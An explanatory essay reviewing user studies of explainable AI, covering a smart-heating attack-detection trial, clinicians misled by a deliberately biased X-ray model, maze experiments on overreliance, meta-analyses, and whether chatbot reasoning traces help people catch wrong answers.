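Most people searched the log for changes they hadn't made. Ernesto saw that a profile had changed, opened the log and read that he had set the temperature himself, which he knew he hadn't. Carrie found entries of seven degrees. People can do this check with no knowledge of the model and hardly any of heating, because they can compare the entry with their own memory. This fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful when they let a person verify something.

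Isaad checked the log only for actions that weren't his. This is a sound way to detect simple attacks, but it misses concealed attacks, which leave no such entries, and price attacks, which involve no changes falsely attributed to the user. The log did contain enough information to reveal all three kinds. Every automatic change came with a sentence giving the price, the active profile and the two learned numbers, so a careful reader could have spotted an absurd price or a sudden drop in the preferred temperature. But new entries appeared as often as every half hour, and Ernesto complained that one could get lost in them.

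### Reasoning from the model

Two participants did recognise false prices by reasoning from the model. Simone saw that the line on the profiles page still sloped the right way and that Squid had set a very low temperature because the price was very high. This behaviour was logical, so she first doubted that anything was wrong, but then realised that an attacker could change the price. Maya also worked out that Squid must be reacting to a high price when it chose a temperature around 7 °C.

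Maya avoided a false alarm in the same way. She noticed a target of 15 °C, which the couple would not normally choose, and suspected an attack. The chart showed about 15 °C for a price of 30p, so she concluded that Squid was working correctly. Here an explanation clearly changed what a lay user did. It could also have misled her, because if an attack had tripled a real price of 10p, the target would have been nearly the same. The chart showed that the target followed from the price, but she still had to judge whether the price was real.

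Other people turned what they had learned about the displays into overly rigid rules. Simone thought the line would be flat or rising in the first two kinds of attack. In the example above, the line falls three times as steeply as before, so a profile in that state would pass her test.

Klara once inferred an attack because the price-sensitivity gauge was in the red. The red zones only marked values outside the typical range, and a household could reach them without an attack. On a new profile, one manual change to 17 °C at the average price is enough. Simone and Theo normally kept their home at 16 to 17 °C, so a household like theirs could trigger the signal just by setting its usual temperature. Carrie's gauge was often in the red, and she realised that her own choices were partly responsible. Maya distrusted the gauge for the same reason. It still helped some users, such as Debora, who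 caught a concealed attack because the gauge looked wrong when the log showed nothing.

Missed attacks were often related to what participants expected. Mara knew something odd was happening to the prices but had not imagined this kind of attack. "I guess I detected what I expected", she said. Debora noticed a strange temperature in the log but dismissed it because she found nothing else. Theo missed both price attacks. Simone pointed out that his routine of checking the side panel and then the log would have worked if he had happened to look during one.

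### Starting again from 22 degrees

Households could fix a corrupted model by resetting it, which replaced everything Squid had learned in that profile with the original formula. They reset a single profile 0.7 times on average in the first phase and 6.1 times in the second. A reset was the right response to four of the six attacks, so some of the extra resets were probably false alarms. Others may have been second attempts, because if a household reset a profile during an attack, the next false change corrupted it again.

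Manual temperature changes fell at the same time, from about ten a week per household to five. Some people had stopped teaching the system. Ernesto gave up because retraining took effort and another attack would force him to start again. The remedy had protected households from the attacker's model, but it had also removed their own, and by then they were living largely with the researchers' default settings.

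A reset did nothing against a price attack. The right response was to switch to manual control and tell the provider. During the four weeks of attacks, households turned the valve fully on or off by hand less than once each on average, which is consistent with how seldom they recognised a false price.

Participants doubted that anyone would go to such trouble to chill one room. When the researchers suggested that the attacks could be part of a larger attack on the energy grid, participants found the idea more plausible, but they generally thought the software company or the energy supplier should deal with it. For false prices, at least, the software company is much better placed than users to do so. It could compare the prices in its app with those the supplier had published and would quickly detect a tripled price.

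## Doctors, nurses and data scientists: whether expertise is enough

If explanations fail lay users only because they lack domain knowledge, professionals should do well with explanations in their own field. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example of how this should work. Deasy and colleagues built a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Clinicians know that people often call a priest because they expect a death, so they can see that the model would go wrong if visiting patterns changed. Most laypeople could work this out too, but would have more trouble if the suspicious input were a blood test.

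### A model that mistook age for pneumonia

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when an AI's diagnosis rests on bad reasons. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

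The clinicians judged two patients without a model's ratings and six with them. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model for three of those six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these faults to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

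The following accuracies come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on a radiology news site.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmaps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, mostly because they diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy by about two points, but the gain was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have reversed a fair part of the original loss or none of it.

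These clinicians knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and they could have kept their usual accuracy of about 73% by ignoring the biased model. Jabbour pointed out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. AuntMinnie reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. If they took the heatmap for a rough pointer to the chest, a coloured collarbone would not have alarmed them. The predictions may also have seemed plausible, because pneumonia is common in very old people.

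The participants were younger than average for their professions and answered a web survey without examining an actual patient. They were also clinicians who make treatment decisions, and clinicians in other roles might understand such heatmaps better.

### Data scientists and students of AI

Perhaps the clinicians needed to know more about AI. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who build models for a living. They watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and later surveyed 197. Five of the 11 used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, a glass-box model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

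The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem, even though the researchers asked directly about age and income, and it takes no training to find it odd that people would earn more at 38 than at 37 or 39. Three saw that two inputs recorded the same information about education. Only one saw that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

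Ten of the 11 participants recognised that changes in the data since 1994 could be a problem for the model, but the researchers had asked them directly whether it would still work, so they didn't need to discover this from a chart. All 11 had an explanation tool, so the experiment can't show how many faults they would have found without one.

Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced charts. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a standard tutorial. Participants leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less.

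Knowledge of AI can give people another reason to trust an explanation that explains very little. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 university students taking an AI course with 83 people of similar age who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move, and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, and did not show why one move was better than another.

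The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, although most couldn't tell what the numbers meant. People without an AI background also trusted the numbers, but for a different reason. One considered the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. This group had no preference on intelligence, but preferred the robot that announced its moves on every other measure.

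Ehsan and colleagues asked people to rank robots, so their results concern impressions rather than decisions. Third-year students are also not yet professionals. But these students had just taken exams on this kind of program, and their training seems to have made them confident that they could make sense of the numbers later.

### Advice for people who plan nurses' shifts

People who like an explanation may not act differently because of it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool on 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at a hospital. The tool suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. Each participant judged six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eye-tracking glasses recorded where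 they looked.

Most participants found the reasons useful, and several said reasons made them more willing to follow the advice, but their behaviour hardly changed. Without reasons, they accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions, and their average confidence was 5.69 on a seven-point scale. With reasons, the averages were 4.50 and 5.75.

The reasons did change where participants looked. The share of viewing time spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%. Total viewing time stayed at about 160 seconds, so participants spent less time on the plan, which they could have used to check whether a shift really had too many nurses. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the reasons reassured people and replaced checking. It's also possible that the reasons helped experienced planners see what to look for and saved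 them time. The study measured how many suggestions people accepted but not whether those suggestions were good, so its results can't show which explanation is right. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

Despite years of planning shifts, the same people had trouble with forecasts of staffing needs. Each forecast showed its uncertainty as a shaded band (a prediction interval), as in the heating trial. When asked for the most or least uncertain days, many participants picked the days when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest. Participants scored between 0.28 and 0.50 on these questions, where 1 is a perfect answer, compared with about 0.95 when asked which days needed action. A note on how to read the band didn't fix this here either.

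Adding the band also lowered average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94. Lower confidence would be a sensible reaction to an uncertain forecast, but people who misread the band can't have been reacting to the uncertainty it showed.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Two experiments with professionals had clearly better results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to find lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 from an AI system, and about half also saw a heatmap. The scores were identical in both groups, so only the heatmaps could account for a difference.

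Because defects and lesions were rare, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on faulty cases with the rate on sound ones. The AI alone scored 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmaps | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
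| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists, and both improvements were statistically significant. Neither group worked more slowly with the heatmaps.

Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help experts follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The heatmaps helped experts overrule wrong predictions only in the factory. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer of the AI's errors than radiologists without them.

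Even in the factory, catching the AI's errors accounted for little of the change. The AI's success rates imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. On average, workers with heatmaps therefore rejected about ten fewer correct predictions than workers without them, and accepted about 0.5 fewer wrong ones. The AI was also wrong about five of the 50 X-rays. Radiologists with heatmaps followed, on average, about four more correct predictions and about 0.3 more wrong ones. In both experiments, heatmaps helped mainly by reducing underreliance. This was useful in the factory, where workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects and workers without them found 82%. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study needed help reducing overreliance.

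The researchers repeated the factory task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers, who averaged nearly 14 years of experience. On this task, people could get most of the benefit without domain knowledge.

### Why the factory was different

In the factory, workers could see the answer in the area the heatmap marked. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board, so if the heatmap marked a corner, she could compare the two pictures and see whether a component was missing. Jabbour's heatmaps let clinicians check only the model's reason. A coloured collarbone was good evidence that the rating was worthless, but clinicians still had to use the history, laboratory results and X-ray together to work out whether the patient had pneumonia.

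The radiologists' task was somewhere in between. They could look at the marked spot, but lung lesions are often small, and a radiologist looking in the right place may still be unable to tell whether one is there.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, and a similar limit may explain one of its results. The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. By then there was less room for improvement, and the surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so practice may have contributed to the final score. The study was one of only eight, out of 51, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

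The models also failed in different ways. The factory AI made occasional mistakes, and Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as possible causes. Jabbour's biased models, which clinicians saw in half of their AI-assisted cases, made the same mistake about a whole class of patients. An explanation that mainly makes people more willing to agree will do well with an accurate model and badly with a poor one. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' overall share of correct answers by about eight percentage points with an AI that was right 90% of the time. If the radiologists had followed and overruled predictions at the same rates with an AI that was right half the time, the gain would have been about 1.4 points, though they might have become more suspicious of such an AI.

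Senoner and colleagues offer another reason for the gap. They cite an earlier study, apparently Jabbour's, in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, and suggest that also seeing biased explanations had reduced participants' trust. But the clinicians lost 11 points of accuracy by trusting the biased model, so a lack of trust doesn't seem to explain the small gain.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. Factory workers spent about five seconds on each board and still benefited, because five seconds is enough to compare one corner of two pictures, though checking a diagnosis takes longer. An editorial published with Jabbour's study, quoted by AuntMinnie, warned that time pressure on clinicians would probably make such errors worse. The heatmaps might therefore help even less in a busy hospital than they did in the survey.

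Domain knowledge is not enough. Jabbour's clinicians had it, but most of the damage from the biased model remained. Knowledge of AI wasn't enough for Kaur's data scientists either, although experience helped somewhat. None of the studies here tested people who knew both the subject and the explanation method thoroughly, so that combination might still be enough.

Readers need domain knowledge of their own only when nothing else provides it. The novices who inspected circuit boards did well without it because a picture of a faultless board showed them what they needed to know. A refused loan applicant has no such example of a sound application, so she has to know already what one looks like.

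## When explanations help people without expertise: the maze experiments

Few experiments with explanations have had results as good as the one in which novices inspected circuit boards. Several researchers have combined the results of many experiments and found that, on average, explanations do very little to improve the decisions people make with an AI's predictions.

### The average over many experiments

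A meta-analysis combines experiments that used different tasks and scales. To make the results comparable, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.1 means one more correct answer per hundred questions.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started from 393 articles, but only nine met all their criteria. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analyzed 27 articles, including some of the same ones. The table gives the average effects with 95% confidence intervals.

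| | Explained predictions compared with predictions alone | Explained predictions compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 articles (2022) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| 27 articles (2026) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

The first column draws on 999 observations in 2022 and 7,706 participants in 2026. People clearly do better with explained predictions than with no AI, but most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

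Haag's average of 0.09 is statistically significant, but it may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based partly on how the researchers had assigned people to groups. The average effect was 0.05 in the 17 studies with a low risk, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall average falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero.

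The type of explanation made no significant difference. The averages were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The advantage of examples over attributions in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues may therefore not be general. Haag suggests that how well the presentation suits the task matters more.

A small average can hide large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The most negative result in their collection came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), which itself reported no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect. In Haag's larger collection, removing five of the 68 comparisons eliminated most of the variation, so most experiments seem to agree on a small effect, while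 a few differ from it a lot.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) set a higher standard by comparing people working with AI to whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. If a person scores 70, an AI scores 80 and the two together score 76, the AI has helped the person, but the combination still counts as a loss. The paper covered 370 effects from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the three work. On average, combinations did worse than the better of the two (−0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). They gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and reported that explanations did not account for the difference between gains and losses.

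Bansal, Wu and colleagues observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations in earlier studies had improved people's results only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In that situation, people do better simply by agreeing with the AI more often, as the radiologists with heatmaps may partly have done.

### Who took part

Explanation methods are mostly intended for experts but are usually tested on lay users. In Peters and colleagues' survey of 220 user studies, cited by McAreavey and colleagues, 110 of the 126 purely quantitative studies were aimed at lay users. The averages above therefore probably describe lay users better than they describe doctors or loan officers.

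Peters and colleagues objected that most of the studies drew conclusions that went beyond the people they had sampled. A result from a few dozen online workers may become a claim about "users", which a bank could then apply to pensioners. Most of the studies also gave no justification for their sample size.

Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies from 2018 to 2022, also summarised by McAreavey and colleagues. Explanations made people feel that they understood a system, but did not convince them that it was fair. The overall effect on trust and satisfaction was unclear, though interactive explanations improved both. Rong and colleagues warned that strengthening people's feeling of understanding is not necessarily desirable, since the feeling may be an illusion. The sliders in the defendant experiments may have created such an illusion.

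### A coloured path through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one study, people judged the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories of each ingredient. To check the total, they had to judge every ingredient, which is hardly easier than judging the meal.

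The researchers chose mazes because no one needs domain knowledge to solve one. Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

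The 731 participants across five studies were native English speakers in the United States who did paid tasks online. They practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, before working through 30 easy and medium mazes or about 15 hard ones without feedback. The first study had 340 people, half with the line and half without. The second added 170 people who got the path in words ("left, up, right, up…"). In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

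The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the line to the suggestion | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding the line to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding the line to the suggestion | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Line instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Line instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
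| Bonus of 50 cents instead of one | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Adding the line, when there was a bonus | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The units appear to be log-odds, because other intervals in the same paper run past 150, which is impossible for percentages. If so, a reduction of 1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 5.7. A person who would accept six out of ten wrong exits without the line would accept about two out of ten with it.

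The line clearly helped on hard mazes, and helped again with new participants in the fourth study. It made no detectable difference on easy mazes. The result for medium mazes leans towards a benefit, but the interval is too wide to confirm one. An exploratory analysis also found that the line improved overall accuracy on hard mazes, so people were not just distrusting everything.

The written directions described the same kind of path as the line, but the reader had to trace it through the maze one word at a time. In a further exploratory analysis, people with written directions relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people with no explanation. A complete and accurate explanation can still be useless if checking it is too much work.

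The third study made the errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit, but each saw only about three errors, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could easily be above zero. The blue line also depends on software that can recognise an illegal move, and a developer with such software could use it to stop the AI from suggesting that exit.

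### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people choose between accepting the AI's suggestion, checking it, and solving the maze themselves. People weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

In this invented example, a participant faces a hard maze and earns 50 cents for a correct answer. A minute of effort feels to her like losing 10 cents. Solving the maze takes three minutes, following written directions takes two minutes, and following the line takes 12 seconds. The AI is right 80% of the time, and if she finds an error, she solves the maze herself.

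- Accepting the suggestion is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents.
- Solving the maze is worth 50 − 30 = 20 cents.
- Checking the line is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (50 − 30) − 2 = 42 cents.
- Checking the written directions is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (50 − 30) − 20 = 24 cents.

Her best choice is to check if she has the line and to accept if she has written directions or no explanation, in which case she will be wrong one time in five. On an easy maze that takes six seconds to solve, solving is worth 49 cents and beats accepting even without an explanation, so the line adds almost nothing. If the bonus falls to one cent, the time needed for even a 12-second check on the hard maze is worth more than the check could earn.

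Checking is worthwhile when it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by what she would gain by finding it. In the example, this limit is 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to one cent, and even following the coloured line to check the answer would no longer be worthwhile. A better AI would therefore give people less reason to check, and they would miss a larger share of the remaining errors. This is harmless with mazes but more serious when a rare error can send someone to jail.

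People are not this calculating. Participants in the first study had no bonus and the coloured line still helped them, so they must have cared about something besides money. A few said they enjoyed the mazes. But the fifth study suggests that people do value being able to check the AI easily. In that study, 76 participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward, adjusted after each choice, for a maze that also came with an explanation. People gave up about 19 more credits, worth just under two cents, for the coloured line than for the written directions.

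Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in two preregistered studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants. Their explanation is that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was easy to skim for key words, and a good number of participants said they had done this. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it afterwards. The clear evidence for the theory comes from the maze task, which was designed to suit it, and reading a passage is closer to what people do with AI than solving a maze.

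### Which answers a reader can check

The maze results fit Fok and Weld's argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. A line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so the reader doesn't have to trust the AI or know how it found the path.

Few everyday questions allow such a complete check.

| Question | What the reader can check | What remains uncertain |
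|---|---|---|
| Which exit leads out of the maze? | Whether the path crosses a wall | Nothing |
| Is this restaurant bill correct? | Each dish, its price and the sum | Nothing |
| Can I change trains in Leeds? | The two times in the timetable | Whether the first train is late |
| Is this the quickest way to the airport? | Whether the roads connect | Whether another way is quicker |
| Will this applicant repay the loan? | Her income and missed payments | Whether she will repay |

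In the last row, the applicant can correct a mistake in her records, which may matter a great deal to her. But the forecast could be wrong even if every record is right, and feature attributions may not reveal this, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. The line through their maze shows in full how the AI reached its answer, while methods such as SHAP give a rough idea of the model's tendencies and do not necessarily show users whether a prediction is true.

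Even when people can check an explanation, doing so may take too much effort. In the smart heating trial, people could easily compare the log with their own memory, but comparing a false energy price with the supplier's published prices would have taken more effort than seemed worthwhile for a cold kitchen. Showing a source passage beside a chatbot's answer can make checking easier.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could not check the answers. The researchers showed 320 online participants a table of facts about a person and asked whether that person earned more than a certain amount or had passed a course. Everyone also saw a prediction, which the researchers had generated in March 2025 with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. These predictions were right about 70% of the time.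 Three-quarters of the participants also read a reason written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The reasons did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the predictions more often, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. We would expect this from the cost–benefit account, because a fluent paragraph about a student's study time and health doesn't make it easier for the reader to find out whether the student passed.

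Explanations can improve people's decisions even when they don't let people verify the model's answer. In the older study re-analysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, explanations improved decisions about deceptive texts, although a highlighted word can't prove that a review is fake. People may have gained by agreeing more with a model that was better at the task, as Bansal and colleagues described. They may also have learned what to look for. Verification is still probably the most reliable way for an explanation to expose a particular error.

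Domain knowledge also matters under this argument because it makes checking easier. Someone who grew up reading Kannada can check a digit at a glance, while a newcomer to the script will find it easier to accept the network's answer. A mathematical proof is an extreme case because it is completely checkable, but only by people who can follow it. An explanation that lets its author verify an answer can therefore still leave a lay user no choice but to trust that answer.

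### Making people think first

If people accept advice too easily, a designer can also make accepting it harder. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think for themselves, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance, but people also followed fewer of the AI's correct predictions. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

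In the maze example, suppose the participant has to wait two minutes for the AI's suggestion. If the wait feels like losing 20 cents, accepting the suggestion is worth 20 cents instead of 40, and solving the maze becomes just as attractive. She will probably make fewer careless mistakes. But the wait makes her best option worse, while the coloured line made it slightly better, so it's not surprising that people disliked being slowed down.

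Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much their participants enjoyed effortful thinking. On hard mazes, they found no clear sign that this trait changed the effect of the coloured line. On medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that the line reduced overreliance most among people who disliked effortful thinking. If that holds up, explanations that are easy to check could help even the people who are least likely to work an answer out for themselves.

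Asking people to answer before they see the AI's prediction doesn't reliably keep them from giving up a correct answer. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, people who first judged the cases alone gave up many correct answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether people would have given up more correct answers without judging the cases first.

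Feedback may be a better use of people's effort. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* found that only a few of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection told participants whether their answers were right. These experiments tended to report that people and AI did better together than either did alone, especially when participants also got explanations. But they may have differed from the rest in other ways, and feedback does not guarantee that explanations will help. Marusich and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after each of their 20 cases, and the written reasons still did not make them more accurate. Twenty cases may be too few to learn from, particularly when similar students can get different results. An applicant who is refused a loan has only one case and will never find out whether she would have repaid.

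## Chatbot answers with reasons: persuasion and checking

A chatbot can give a reason for almost any answer in ordinary language, so a lay user doesn't need to know what a Shapley value is or how to read a heatmap. Language models can also put older kinds of explanation into words. In 2025, Martens and colleagues used them to turn SHAP attributions and counterfactuals into short stories. According to Marusich and colleagues, general users found the stories more convincing than the originals about nine times out of ten. The SHAP stories also tended to improve people's understanding of the model a lot, but did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with it.

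Most chatbot answers come without attributions. The reason a chatbot gives is more generated text, and it may not describe how the model produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. A plausible explanation reads as coherent and understandable, a faithful one matches the model's computation, and a useful one helps the reader achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

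How much faithfulness matters to a lay user depends on why she is asking. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether her off-peak ticket is valid on the 10:15 train, and it answers yes, because off-peak tickets are valid on that line after 9:30. If the rule is real, she can travel, even if the model reached its answer some other way. A refused loan applicant, however, can't learn how to get the loan from a reason that is true of borrowers in general but played no part in the bank's decision.

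Unlike attributions, which describe only the model, written reasons can include claims about the world that users can check. The traveller, for example, can look up the railway ticket rule about 9:30. However, an invented rule would be just as easy to read.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Chatbot users see three main kinds of written reason. A reasoning trace is the text in which some models work through the problem step by step before answering. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, which another model may write. A post-hoc justification is an argument that a model writes to support an existing answer.

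*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Of the explanations a chatbot can give, the trace looks most like a record of how the model reached its answer, and producing one makes models more accurate. But the paper cites experiments in which traces did not need to make sense for the answers to be correct, and in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. A trace is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

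### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues tested whether such reasons help people notice wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

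The participants had studied these subjects at school, so they had more domain knowledge than many lay users. Palod and colleagues chose them because people with no background would find every explanation equally opaque. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

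The main measure was false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Because half of the answers were wrong, a person who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
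| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Answer and trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Answer and justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The paper also gives slightly different accuracies for some groups. The ones in the table are consistent with the acceptance rates, since each is the average of the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected.)

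Palod and colleagues write that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people who knew so little could not tell a right answer from a wrong one without an explanation. That is plausible, since this group did barely better than chance, but it also means the explanations may have helped.

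The two acceptance rates are more informative than false trust, which falls when people accept more right answers even if they catch no more errors. This happened with traces: people who saw one accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. Justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four. The arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. Summaries did too, by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues describe the arguments for and against as the only explanation that did both.

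With about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance. The paper's statistical tests compare every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against. None compares traces or justifications with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the claim about increased false trust. Two of the 12 tests on people's judgements were significant. Compared with people who saw arguments for and against, those who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements, and those who saw a justification accepted more wrong answers. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests.

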